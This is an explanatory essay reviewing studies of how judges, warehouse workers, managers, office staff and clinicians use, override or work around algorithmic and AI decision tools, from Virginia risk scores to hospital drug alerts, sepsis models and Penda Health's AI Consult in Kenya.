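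Ethical objections had arisen a decade earlier, when Abrams emailed public defenders about a planned randomised test of such a tool. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a hostile blog post, argued that public defenders had no right to put clients at risk for an experiment that might fail. Lawyers want evidence that a tool helps before they use it on real cases, but nobody can produce that evidence until enough lawyers use it.

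The experiment is strong evidence that neither accuracy nor enthusiasm guarantees that people will use a tool. It is weaker evidence that not using it harmed anyone, because predicting a sentence accurately doesn't necessarily lead to a better one.

Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, interviewed 17 public defenders, who worried about invented citations, poor legal reasoning, ignorance of state law and breaches of confidentiality. They were more open to tools that find things, such as a useful brief or a relevant passage in a mass of evidence. With New Jersey's public defender office, Stammbach and Henderson built a tool that searches thousands of the office's own appellate briefs and other internal documents. Lawyers there already consulted these documents and often began their research by looking for an old brief, so the tool fits an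 existing habit. They can also check its answers. One of the office's lawyers says that defenders now have more time with clients, but Stammbach and Henderson are describing their own product and give no usage figures.

### Judges who have other goals

Judges in many American courts receive an advisory risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the use of these scores in Virginia, which introduced them for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison.

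Judges paid attention to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for recommending diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for it.

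The scores also didn't achieve what their supporters had hoped. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so total incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change. If judges had become better at choosing whom to lock up, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

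Judges departed from the tool's recommendations partly because of defendants' age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Young defendants' sentences grew 12 percent longer relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53 percent in the simulation.

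Whether the judges were wrong depends on what a sentence is for. If the only goal is to prevent crime, they were discarding one of the best predictors available. But if a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same offence, the judges had to consider more than the risk the tool predicted. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. A higher response rate would have brought both effects, and measuring the tool's accuracy can't determine how to weigh them.

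Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same high scores. The tool was also a weak predictor, explaining less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions, although it could still sort many defendants by risk.

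Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* gives a more favourable view of such tools. Yi-Jen Ho, lead author of the study it describes, concludes that following AI recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. This is hard to establish by comparing cases where judges followed the advice with cases where they didn't. If judges reject recommendations of leniency when they notice signs of danger the tool missed, those defendants might have reoffended more whatever the sentence.

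Low response rates also occur outside Virginia. *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020) quotes an earlier report by Stevenson and Doleac on bail in Kentucky, where release without a cash payment was the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The median judge granted such release to only 37 percent of these defendants.

### A tool that judges barely noticed

People sometimes ignore a tool for reasons other than distrust. In 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores defendants from 0 to 18, using factors such as age and previous convictions. Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges and several officials about it for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised it, so general hostility to algorithms can't explain the judges' response.

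The tool had little in it for judges to use by the time they received it. Critics had argued for years that it would worsen racial bias, and probation officers had complained about the extra work. The state's sentencing commission responded by removing the most controversial parts, including the display of the score. Judges saw only the words "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt judges to order a background report, which might lead to a different sentence.

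But counties already had their own customs about when to order these reports. None of the judges wanted to change their practice, according to Pruss's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and some didn't know they were supposed to use the tool. Pruss attributes the disuse to these customs, the cuts to the tool and poor communication with judges. The commission found in an early analysis that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

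Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and those who did were probably more familiar with such tools than most. This makes their indifference more striking, though interviews with 15 judges can't show how often judges across the state use the tools.

The case complicates the argument for weaker systems. The commission weakened its tool to make it more acceptable, and judges still ignored it. The changes addressed the objections of the public, who would never use the tool, and removed whatever might have interested the judges. Reducing a tool's performance increases its use only if doing so removes something that bothers its users.

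Nobody could have predicted this outcome from the tool's technical review. Outside researchers audited the tool's validity, accuracy and fairness before its launch but, according to Pruss, they projected its effects by assuming that judges would always follow it.

### Packing boxes, stocking machines and cutting prices

Companies can measure deviations more easily than courts can, because they record both the instruction and what the worker did. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and packing took longer when they did.

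Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons. Sometimes the workers had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too complicated, and they were unable or unwilling to carry it out. An algorithm that minimises empty space tends to choose the smallest box that can hold the order, which can make the items hard to fit.

The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to suggest a larger box for those orders. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted orders, the share for which workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

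The new algorithm was worse by design on the old benchmark, which rewarded full boxes. It still did better in the warehouse, because workers mostly did not use the old algorithm's tightest solutions. This is perhaps the best field evidence that a company can gain by giving up some theoretical performance. But the improvement was modest, and workers still rejected nearly a quarter of the targeted boxes.

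Kawaguchi (2021), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but some followed it more when it used their own sales forecasts. As in the laboratory, people seemed more willing to accept a recommendation they had helped to shape.

Managers may also ignore good advice because they are focused on a different measure from the one it is meant to improve. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where a program recommended price cuts and managers made the decisions. Managers kept closer to the program's prices when it forecast that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca infer that managers were thinking mostly about stock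 and sales, which they saw every day, while the program was designed to maximise revenue. Two changes that drew attention to revenue led managers to follow the program more closely and increased revenue, so the company got more from its existing program without needing a weaker one.

### When is it right to deviate?

A tool that is more accurate than a worker on average can still be less accurate in the cases where the worker overrules it. Suppose a program is right 80 percent of the time and a worker alone would be right 70 percent of the time. The worker overrules the program in 10 percent of cases, and in those cases the worker is right 60 percent of the time, while the program would have been right 40 percent. Together they are right in 82 percent of cases, more than either alone. If the worker had overruled the same number of cases at random and been right in 70 percent of them, the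 total would have been 79 percent.

So judging a deviation means estimating what would have happened in that case if the worker had followed the tool. The warehouse researchers could estimate this fairly well because they could send similar orders through both algorithms. It is harder to estimate in court cases, because nobody can observe what an imprisoned defendant would have done if released.

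The Alibaba workers who found a better way to pack an order were right to deviate, and their knowledge could have improved the algorithm. The Virginia judges had a defensible reason for being lenient with young defendants, because the score left out something they had a duty to consider. It is harder to find such a reason for the Zara managers, whose revenue rose when they followed the program more closely, or for the laboratory participants who rejected a model that had the same data as they did and a better record.

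Many deviations won't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. A company that logs every override but not the reasons for them can't tell whether it has a training problem or a faulty tool.

### Using something else instead

People who dislike an approved tool may find another way to do the job. Employees can paste a document into a public chatbot and get an answer in seconds, bypassing their employer's filters and logs. This is a workaround, and it is also displacement if it replaces the use of a safer approved system.

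Many employees appear to break company rules when they use AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

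These figures don't measure how many people abandoned an approved tool. Some employers offered none, and employees may also break the rules while using an approved tool. People may also underreport behaviour that could get them into trouble. Still, if employees hide much of what they do, a company that checks only its approved system's logs could see careful, moderate use and miss riskier use elsewhere.

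When a weaker system is compared with a stronger one, people switching to an unprotected alternative is a worse outcome than people ignoring the system. Someone who ignores a warning program is roughly as safe as if it didn't exist, but someone who moves confidential files to an unprotected service because the protected one is slow may be less safe than before. The stronger system can therefore reduce safety in practice, even if it never makes a mistake with the people who keep using it.

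### The limits of patience

Computer security researchers were studying such workarounds before offices used AI. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) used 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews to find out why employees handled passwords badly. Many had to remember several passwords and change them regularly, so they wrote them down or chose easily guessed variations. Each rule made sense on its own, since a password that changes often is harder to exploit. But the designers assumed people could remember more than they can, and the combined rules led to behaviour that weakened security.

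Adams and Sasse argued that staff lacked information about the threats and that the rules conflicted with their work, whereas security departments had tended to blame careless staff. Their sample was small and partly self-selected, so it provides little evidence of how common each habit was, but they make a good case that the rules caused some of the carelessness.

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) drew on 17 interviews with employees of two large organisations. They suggest that each employee has a limited willingness to put up with security measures. Employees weigh the effort and delay of a measure against its benefits, and comply easily when it demands little of them. Every further demand uses up some of this willingness. Once it has run out, they comply only when doing so is convenient or somebody enforces the rule.

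The budget is a metaphor, and 17 interviews can't measure its size. If it is roughly right, though, the formula for realized protection is incomplete, because it treats each measure separately. A demanding new safeguard could have a reasonable response rate and still reduce total protection, because people make up for the effort by neglecting something else. An organisation would notice this only if it looked at all its measures together.

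*So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) goes further and argues that users are often right to reject security advice. Users are commonly told to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Herley supposes that 180 million Americans spend one minute a day on this, which comes to about 1.1 billion hours a year, worth $15.9 billion at twice the minimum wage. Direct losses from phishing were about $60 million a year. Even if the advice prevented all of these losses, the time spent following it would be worth more than 200 times the money saved.

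The calculation is rough, and it puts a price on minutes that people might not have spent on anything valuable. It also leaves out losses that are hard to count, such as the time victims spend recovering their accounts, but these would have to be enormous to close the gap. A designer who counts only the attacks a measure prevents ignores the time it takes from users.

Herley's reasoning is most convincing when the harm is small and frequent and falls mainly on the person who decides. It is less convincing when one employee's shortcut could expose the records of a million customers. The employee saves a minute while the customers bear most of the loss, so ignoring the rule may be sensible for the employee but bad for everyone else.

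## What happened to alerts and prediction tools in hospitals?

When a doctor ignores a warning about a prescription, the patient bears most of the risk. Hospital computers record what doctors do with each warning, so researchers can study the disuse of safety measures more closely in medicine than in most other fields. The records are easy to misread, though, because many of the warnings doctors dismiss are wrong.

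### How a medication alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert by dismissing it and going ahead. Many systems prompt the doctor for a reason, and some alerts block the order entirely.

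Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe how allergy alerts work at a large hospital in Alabama. The software warns doctors when they order a drug listed as an allergy, such as penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. It also warns about related drugs, such as codeine for a patient whose record lists morphine. Only 9.7 percent of the alerts in 2023 were for the listed drug itself.

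Doctors override most medication alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. In Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 allergy alerts. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52 percent the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

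Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely drop between 52 and 70 percent of these alerts. This seems plausible, although they presumed that patients had tolerated the earlier doses. But dropping the alerts might not make doctors pay attention to the rest. Clinicians still overrode 98.8 percent of alerts when patients had no record of receiving the drug before, and 98.5 percent when the listed reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors at the hospital said they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless reason to get past it. This looks like alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that did not matter.

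Clinicians override some alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 percent from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had a previous drug of this type on record, but only 4 percent for other patients. There were far fewer of these alerts than of the Alabama ones, which may have kept the override rate lower, but the drugs and patients were also different.

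A few badly designed alerts can account for many of a hospital's overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for allergies and drug interactions. Eleven kinds produced nearly half of all overrides. One, an instruction to verify which medicines a patient took at home, appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff took no action 99 percent of the time. It often went off because a physician had opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it.

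Another alert, meant to identify suicidal patients, went off because of old diagnoses such as depression, regardless of why the patient had come in. Nurses overrode it 98 percent of the time. A third alert, about isolating infectious patients, suddenly became a nuisance in April 2023. The clinic had stopped requiring masks for everyone around that time, while the alert's software had stayed the same. An alert can pass its tests and later become useless because the hospital's routines have changed.

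### Which overrides were mistakes?

Doctors are sometimes right to dismiss a warning, so an override rate is not a failure rate. To find out how often they are right, researchers have pharmacists or physicians review patients' charts and judge each override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46 to 96 percent, and reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

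Two kinds of alert can have nearly the same override rate even when doctors wrongly dismiss one far more often than the other. In one of the 23 studies, doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about drug doses for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney ones. So doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 percent of all the allergy alerts and 69 percent of all the kidney alerts.

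The share of overrides that reviewers approved varied widely between studies for some alerts, from none to 95 percent for drug interactions. Hospitals' alerts may differ greatly in quality, but the reviewers may also have applied different standards. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but reviewers at another hospital might not have agreed with them. Some judgements also relied partly on the reason the doctor gave for the override. One of the most common reasons was "will monitor", and a doctor who selects it may not go on to monitor the patient.

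Even clinicians who override alerts unusually often are right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant ones. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68 percent of them appropriate. The other 158 included 34 that put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity, and 26 that risked damage to the heart.

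Harm seems to be concentrated among inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and did no harm. The researchers identified seven drug injuries, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. In a later intensive care study, summarised by CRICO, a Harvard malpractice insurer, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be linked to actual or potential drug injuries.

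If inappropriate overrides are six times as likely as appropriate ones to be linked to an injury, and 80 percent of a hospital's overrides are appropriate, the other 20 percent would account for 60 percent of the injuries linked to overrides. Inappropriate overrides can therefore be a serious problem even in a hospital where doctors are usually right to override.

Doctors may also override an alert and later do what it recommended. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a randomised trial in 15 primary care clinics. When a patient with kidney disease had high blood pressure, the alert recommended a drug and offered an order ready to sign. Doctors overrode the alert 60 percent of the time and postponed it 15 percent of the time. But 49.9 percent of patients in the alert group got care that matched the recommendations, compared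 with 34.6 percent of those whose doctors never saw the alert. Blood pressure also improved more in the alert group.

Many of the doctors apparently took the advice but placed the order later. The alert appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, and one complained that it "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". The randomised comparison showed that the alert worked, but a log of overrides would have made it look mostly useless. In four cases, a doctor also seems to have ordered a drug through the alert by accident, which the log would have wrongly counted as acceptance.

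### Two sepsis warning systems

Hospitals also use models that predict which patients will become seriously ill. Many of these models screen for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and early treatment saves lives.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, while flagging 18 percent of all patients. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

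Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model scored 0.63, substantially below Epic's own figure. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 7 percent of the patients with sepsis were both missed by clinicians and flagged by the model.

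Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. A later study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so in at least one of them it did worse than guessing.

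The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

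At Michigan, the new version would flag about 19 percent of patients to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. In 2021, the old version flagged almost the same share of patients but caught only 33 percent of cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. The 60 percent figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the new version would catch about 42 percent of all cases.

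The new version still produces many false alarms. Across the four systems, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient and testing the model locally before relying on it. They did not study how often doctors act on its alerts or whether more patients survive.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University did look at survival when they studied another system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System). Physicians or advanced practice providers evaluated 89 percent of its alerts. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences in illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points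 lower (a relative reduction of 18.7 percent) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients.

The comparison was not randomised, so patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have differed in other ways from those whose alerts were confirmed late. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that a late response may mean the care team was small or overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert.

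An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that TREWS has no effect, and that half the patients are on calm wards and half on busy ones. On calm wards, 12 percent of patients die and staff confirm 70 percent of alerts promptly. On busy wards, 18 percent die and staff confirm 30 percent promptly. Mortality would then be 13.8 percent among patients with prompt confirmation and 16.2 percent among the rest, so TREWS would appear to reduce deaths by 15 percent.

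Adams and colleagues adjusted for how sick the patients were, but it is hard to adjust for everything that affects how fast a team works. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts about patients with complex or unusual symptoms, who may be harder to save. Some bias could instead make fast responses look less helpful, since staff may respond fastest to patients who look closest to death. A fairer test would randomly give TREWS to some wards and use an intention-to-treat analysis.

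Faster antibiotics probably don't explain the whole difference in deaths. Use of TREWS was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. At that rate, saving 1.85 hours would reduce deaths by about 7 percent. Prompt confirmation may have led to other useful care, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

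The Michigan team tested how well Epic's first model detects sepsis, while Adams and colleagues studied what happened after TREWS had detected it. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show that TREWS succeeded because clinicians used it, or that Epic's model failed because it was inaccurate and tiresome. It also doesn't show which system would save more lives in the same hospital. Clinicians may have used TREWS partly because its alerts were more accurate, in which case accuracy and use would not be competing goals.

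### Scanning a barcode without the patient

Hospitals use barcodes to make sure that each patient gets the right drug. At the bedside, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug's package. The computer compares them with the doctor's order and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. The system works only if the wristband is on the patient who is about to receive the drug.

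In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses in five hospitals used barcode systems when giving medication. They identified 15 types of workaround, in which nurses left out a step, did the steps in the wrong order or added unauthorised ones. The 31 types of cause they listed included torn, smudged or missing barcodes, dead batteries, failed wireless connections, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked.

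A typical workaround might begin when a wristband won't scan. The nurse prints another copy of the patient's barcode and sticks it on a medicine cart, a doorframe or a belt. For the next dose, the nurse scans the copy and the drug in the corridor, and the computer confirms that they match. The nurse then carries the drug to a bedside, perhaps along with drugs for several other patients. If the nurse mixes them up, the computer can't warn of the mistake, because the scanning was done in the corridor.

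Nurses overrode the barcode system's alerts for 4.2 percent of patients and 10.3 percent of medications. These figures wouldn't include cases where a nurse scanned a spare barcode, since the computer would record a successful scan. A hospital could therefore have nearly perfect scanning records but little protection against giving a drug to the wrong patient. As with the office workers who wrote down their passwords, better equipment would probably help more than telling nurses to be careful. The study is old and covered only five hospitals, so it can't show how common such workarounds are today.

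Automated dispensing cabinets allow a different shortcut. These are computerised cupboards that store drugs on the ward and record who takes what. Normally a pharmacist reviews an order before the cabinet releases the drug, but a nurse can override this step and take the drug immediately. In an emergency, waiting for the pharmacist could be more dangerous than skipping the check.

Nurses also use the override when there is no emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 publications, including a 2023 article which warns that frequent overrides of this kind contribute to medication errors. A 2019 review raised the opposite concern, that staff can come to trust the cabinets too much. A ward could have both problems if nurses skip the pharmacist's check and then assume the cabinet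 has given them the right drug.

The cabinets can still do a lot of good. On a French geriatric ward, a system combining cabinets with a dispensing robot reduced wrong-dose errors by 79 percent. At a British mental health hospital, cabinets saved nurses about 66 minutes per ward per day, although the fall in errors was not statistically significant. An override removes only part of the protection, because the cabinet still limits who can open it and records what they remove. To judge overrides fairly, a hospital would need to know how many were emergencies and how often the pharmacist would have caught a mistake.

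### A prediction tool that staff stopped using

Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina at first used, then gradually stopped using, a tool that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital introduced the tool, an Epic model, in November 2017. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and marks those at high risk in red, so that staff can arrange extra help such as an early follow-up appointment. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, penalises hospitals that have too many readmissions.

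A model built into the electronic health records at Duke's three hospitals predicted readmissions reasonably well. In *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support*, Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020) followed 112,409 patients there in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, and 22 to 25 percent of high-risk patients were readmitted, compared with 10 to 12 percent of all patients. They marked about a quarter of patients as high-risk because that was how many the staff could help.

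Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held workshops with case managers, therapists and doctors to find out why use of the score had declined (*Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*). The staff drew diagrams of what had encouraged or discouraged their use of it. The evidence for the decline comes from their accounts, because the researchers did not count how often people looked at the score.

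Staff said penalties made managers worry about readmissions, so managers trained people to use the score. Staff also said that as readmissions approach Medicare's target, the penalty shrinks, managers lose interest and training declines. Researchers call this a balancing loop because success weakens the effort that produced it. At Duke, staff turnover and the COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted training, and pressure to shorten hospital stays competed with the effort to prevent readmissions.

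The score could have stayed in use if staff had seen it help, because they would then have used it more and seen more benefits. But most patients don't come back anyway, and the staff who discharge a patient often don't find out when one does. One resident said that doctors had no evidence of how much difference the score made. Another doctor pointed out that residents train their replacements, so a tool that one group doesn't know about may be forgotten within four years.

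Sperber and colleagues turned the diagrams into a simulation. To calculate the share of readmissions avoided, it multiplies how often staff use the red alerts, how many discharges have one and how well the resulting help works. When the simulated hospital had more competing priorities, managers lost interest sooner and fewer staff received training. When staff needed to see only 3.5 avoided readmissions a month, instead of 100, to believe in the score, they kept using it even after managers lost interest. The researchers chose these numbers to test whether the explanation was consistent, so the simulation can't show how much each loop mattered at Duke.

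In *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, researcher Scott Rockart says the team wanted to get beyond the idea that a good tool should be used and ask why it wasn't. But it isn't clear how well this tool prevented readmissions. The readmission rate stayed about the same through 2018 and 2019, when Duke was actively promoting the tool. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the rate would otherwise have risen.

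The decline in use may not have reduced protection much either. Case managers said the red alerts had taught them which patients needed more questions, and that they now asked these questions as part of their normal assessment. They had learned from the tool, whereas people who rely on automation sometimes lose skills. If they now spot the same patients without looking at the score, using the tool less does little harm, though new colleagues who never used it may not know what to look for.

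## What did the AI Consult studies in Kenya find?

Most studies of medical software look at either its accuracy or how staff respond to it. Researchers in Kenya have followed AI Consult from the choice of its model to patients' health. AI Consult is a language-model program that comments on patients' records at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

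### A button that clinicians had to press

The first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, let clinicians choose a type of advice when they clicked the button. Penda reported that clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits, but other counts are lower. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that they used it in 21.7 percent of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4 to 47 percent over that period, so Penda's figure may describe a later month.

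Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues advise against tools that people have to ask for help, because overconfident people won't ask. When clinicians did use the tool, they chose a one-paragraph summary in 61 percent of requests and a more detailed consultation in 15 percent.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the tool's full consultation. In 62 percent of those visits, the advice led to no change in the record. These included 362 visits in which the tool gave helpful advice but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan.

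The physicians also found potentially harmful advice in 7.8 percent of the tool's responses, whereas Penda's own reviewers had found none in a sample of 100. If the true share were 7.8 percent, the chance of finding none would be about 3 in 10,000, so the two groups probably applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of responses.

Harmful advice made it into the final record, at least in part, in 58 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for beneficial advice. A later audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to benefit from a correction, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians prefer bad advice.

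### Faster answers from a weaker model

In January 2025, Penda launched a second version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record without the patient's name to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It then shows one of three signals:

- Green is a tick, meaning that the model found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
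- Red is a pop-up about a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow.

Penda spent much of its effort on timing. Korom and colleagues describe an early design that checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see if a warning would appear.

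The need for timely advice also led Penda to choose a fast model over reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Responses slowed when many clinicians began using the tool at once, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

This was a sensible choice, but Penda didn't test it by giving some clinicians a slower and stronger model. Nobody knows how many would have stopped paying attention, or how many more errors the stronger model would have caught. Models can differ greatly in performance. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), scores on HealthBench, the company's own test of medical answers, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model that came out too late for Penda's first study.

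OpenAI's further claim that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor" seems too strong. When physicians later rated a sample of visits, they found treatment errors in 34 percent of those where the tool's last signal about treatment was green. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, but a better model could probably have caught others.

### The "left in red" rate

To find out whether clinicians were acting on the warnings, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last signal was red for at least one part of the record, such as the treatment. When a clinician changes the record, the tool checks it again, and the signal usually turns yellow or green if the problem is gone. So if a clinician dismisses a pop-up but fixes the problem later, the visit usually isn't counted as left in red, even though a log of overrides would show only the dismissal.

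The rate means little without a comparison, since clinicians also correct some mistakes without help. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the rest, the tool ran in shadow mode, where it checked every record and logged its signals but showed the clinicians nothing.

At the start, both groups of clinicians left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red, and those who could see the warnings did little better than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found most were sound, so alert quality didn't seem to be the main problem. Some clinicians didn't realise how important the red alerts were, and others filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect medicine. The software also didn't display some alerts reliably.

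From March 2025, Penda worked to get clinicians to use the tool more. Experienced colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and training sessions presented real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers' rates, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those in shadow mode.

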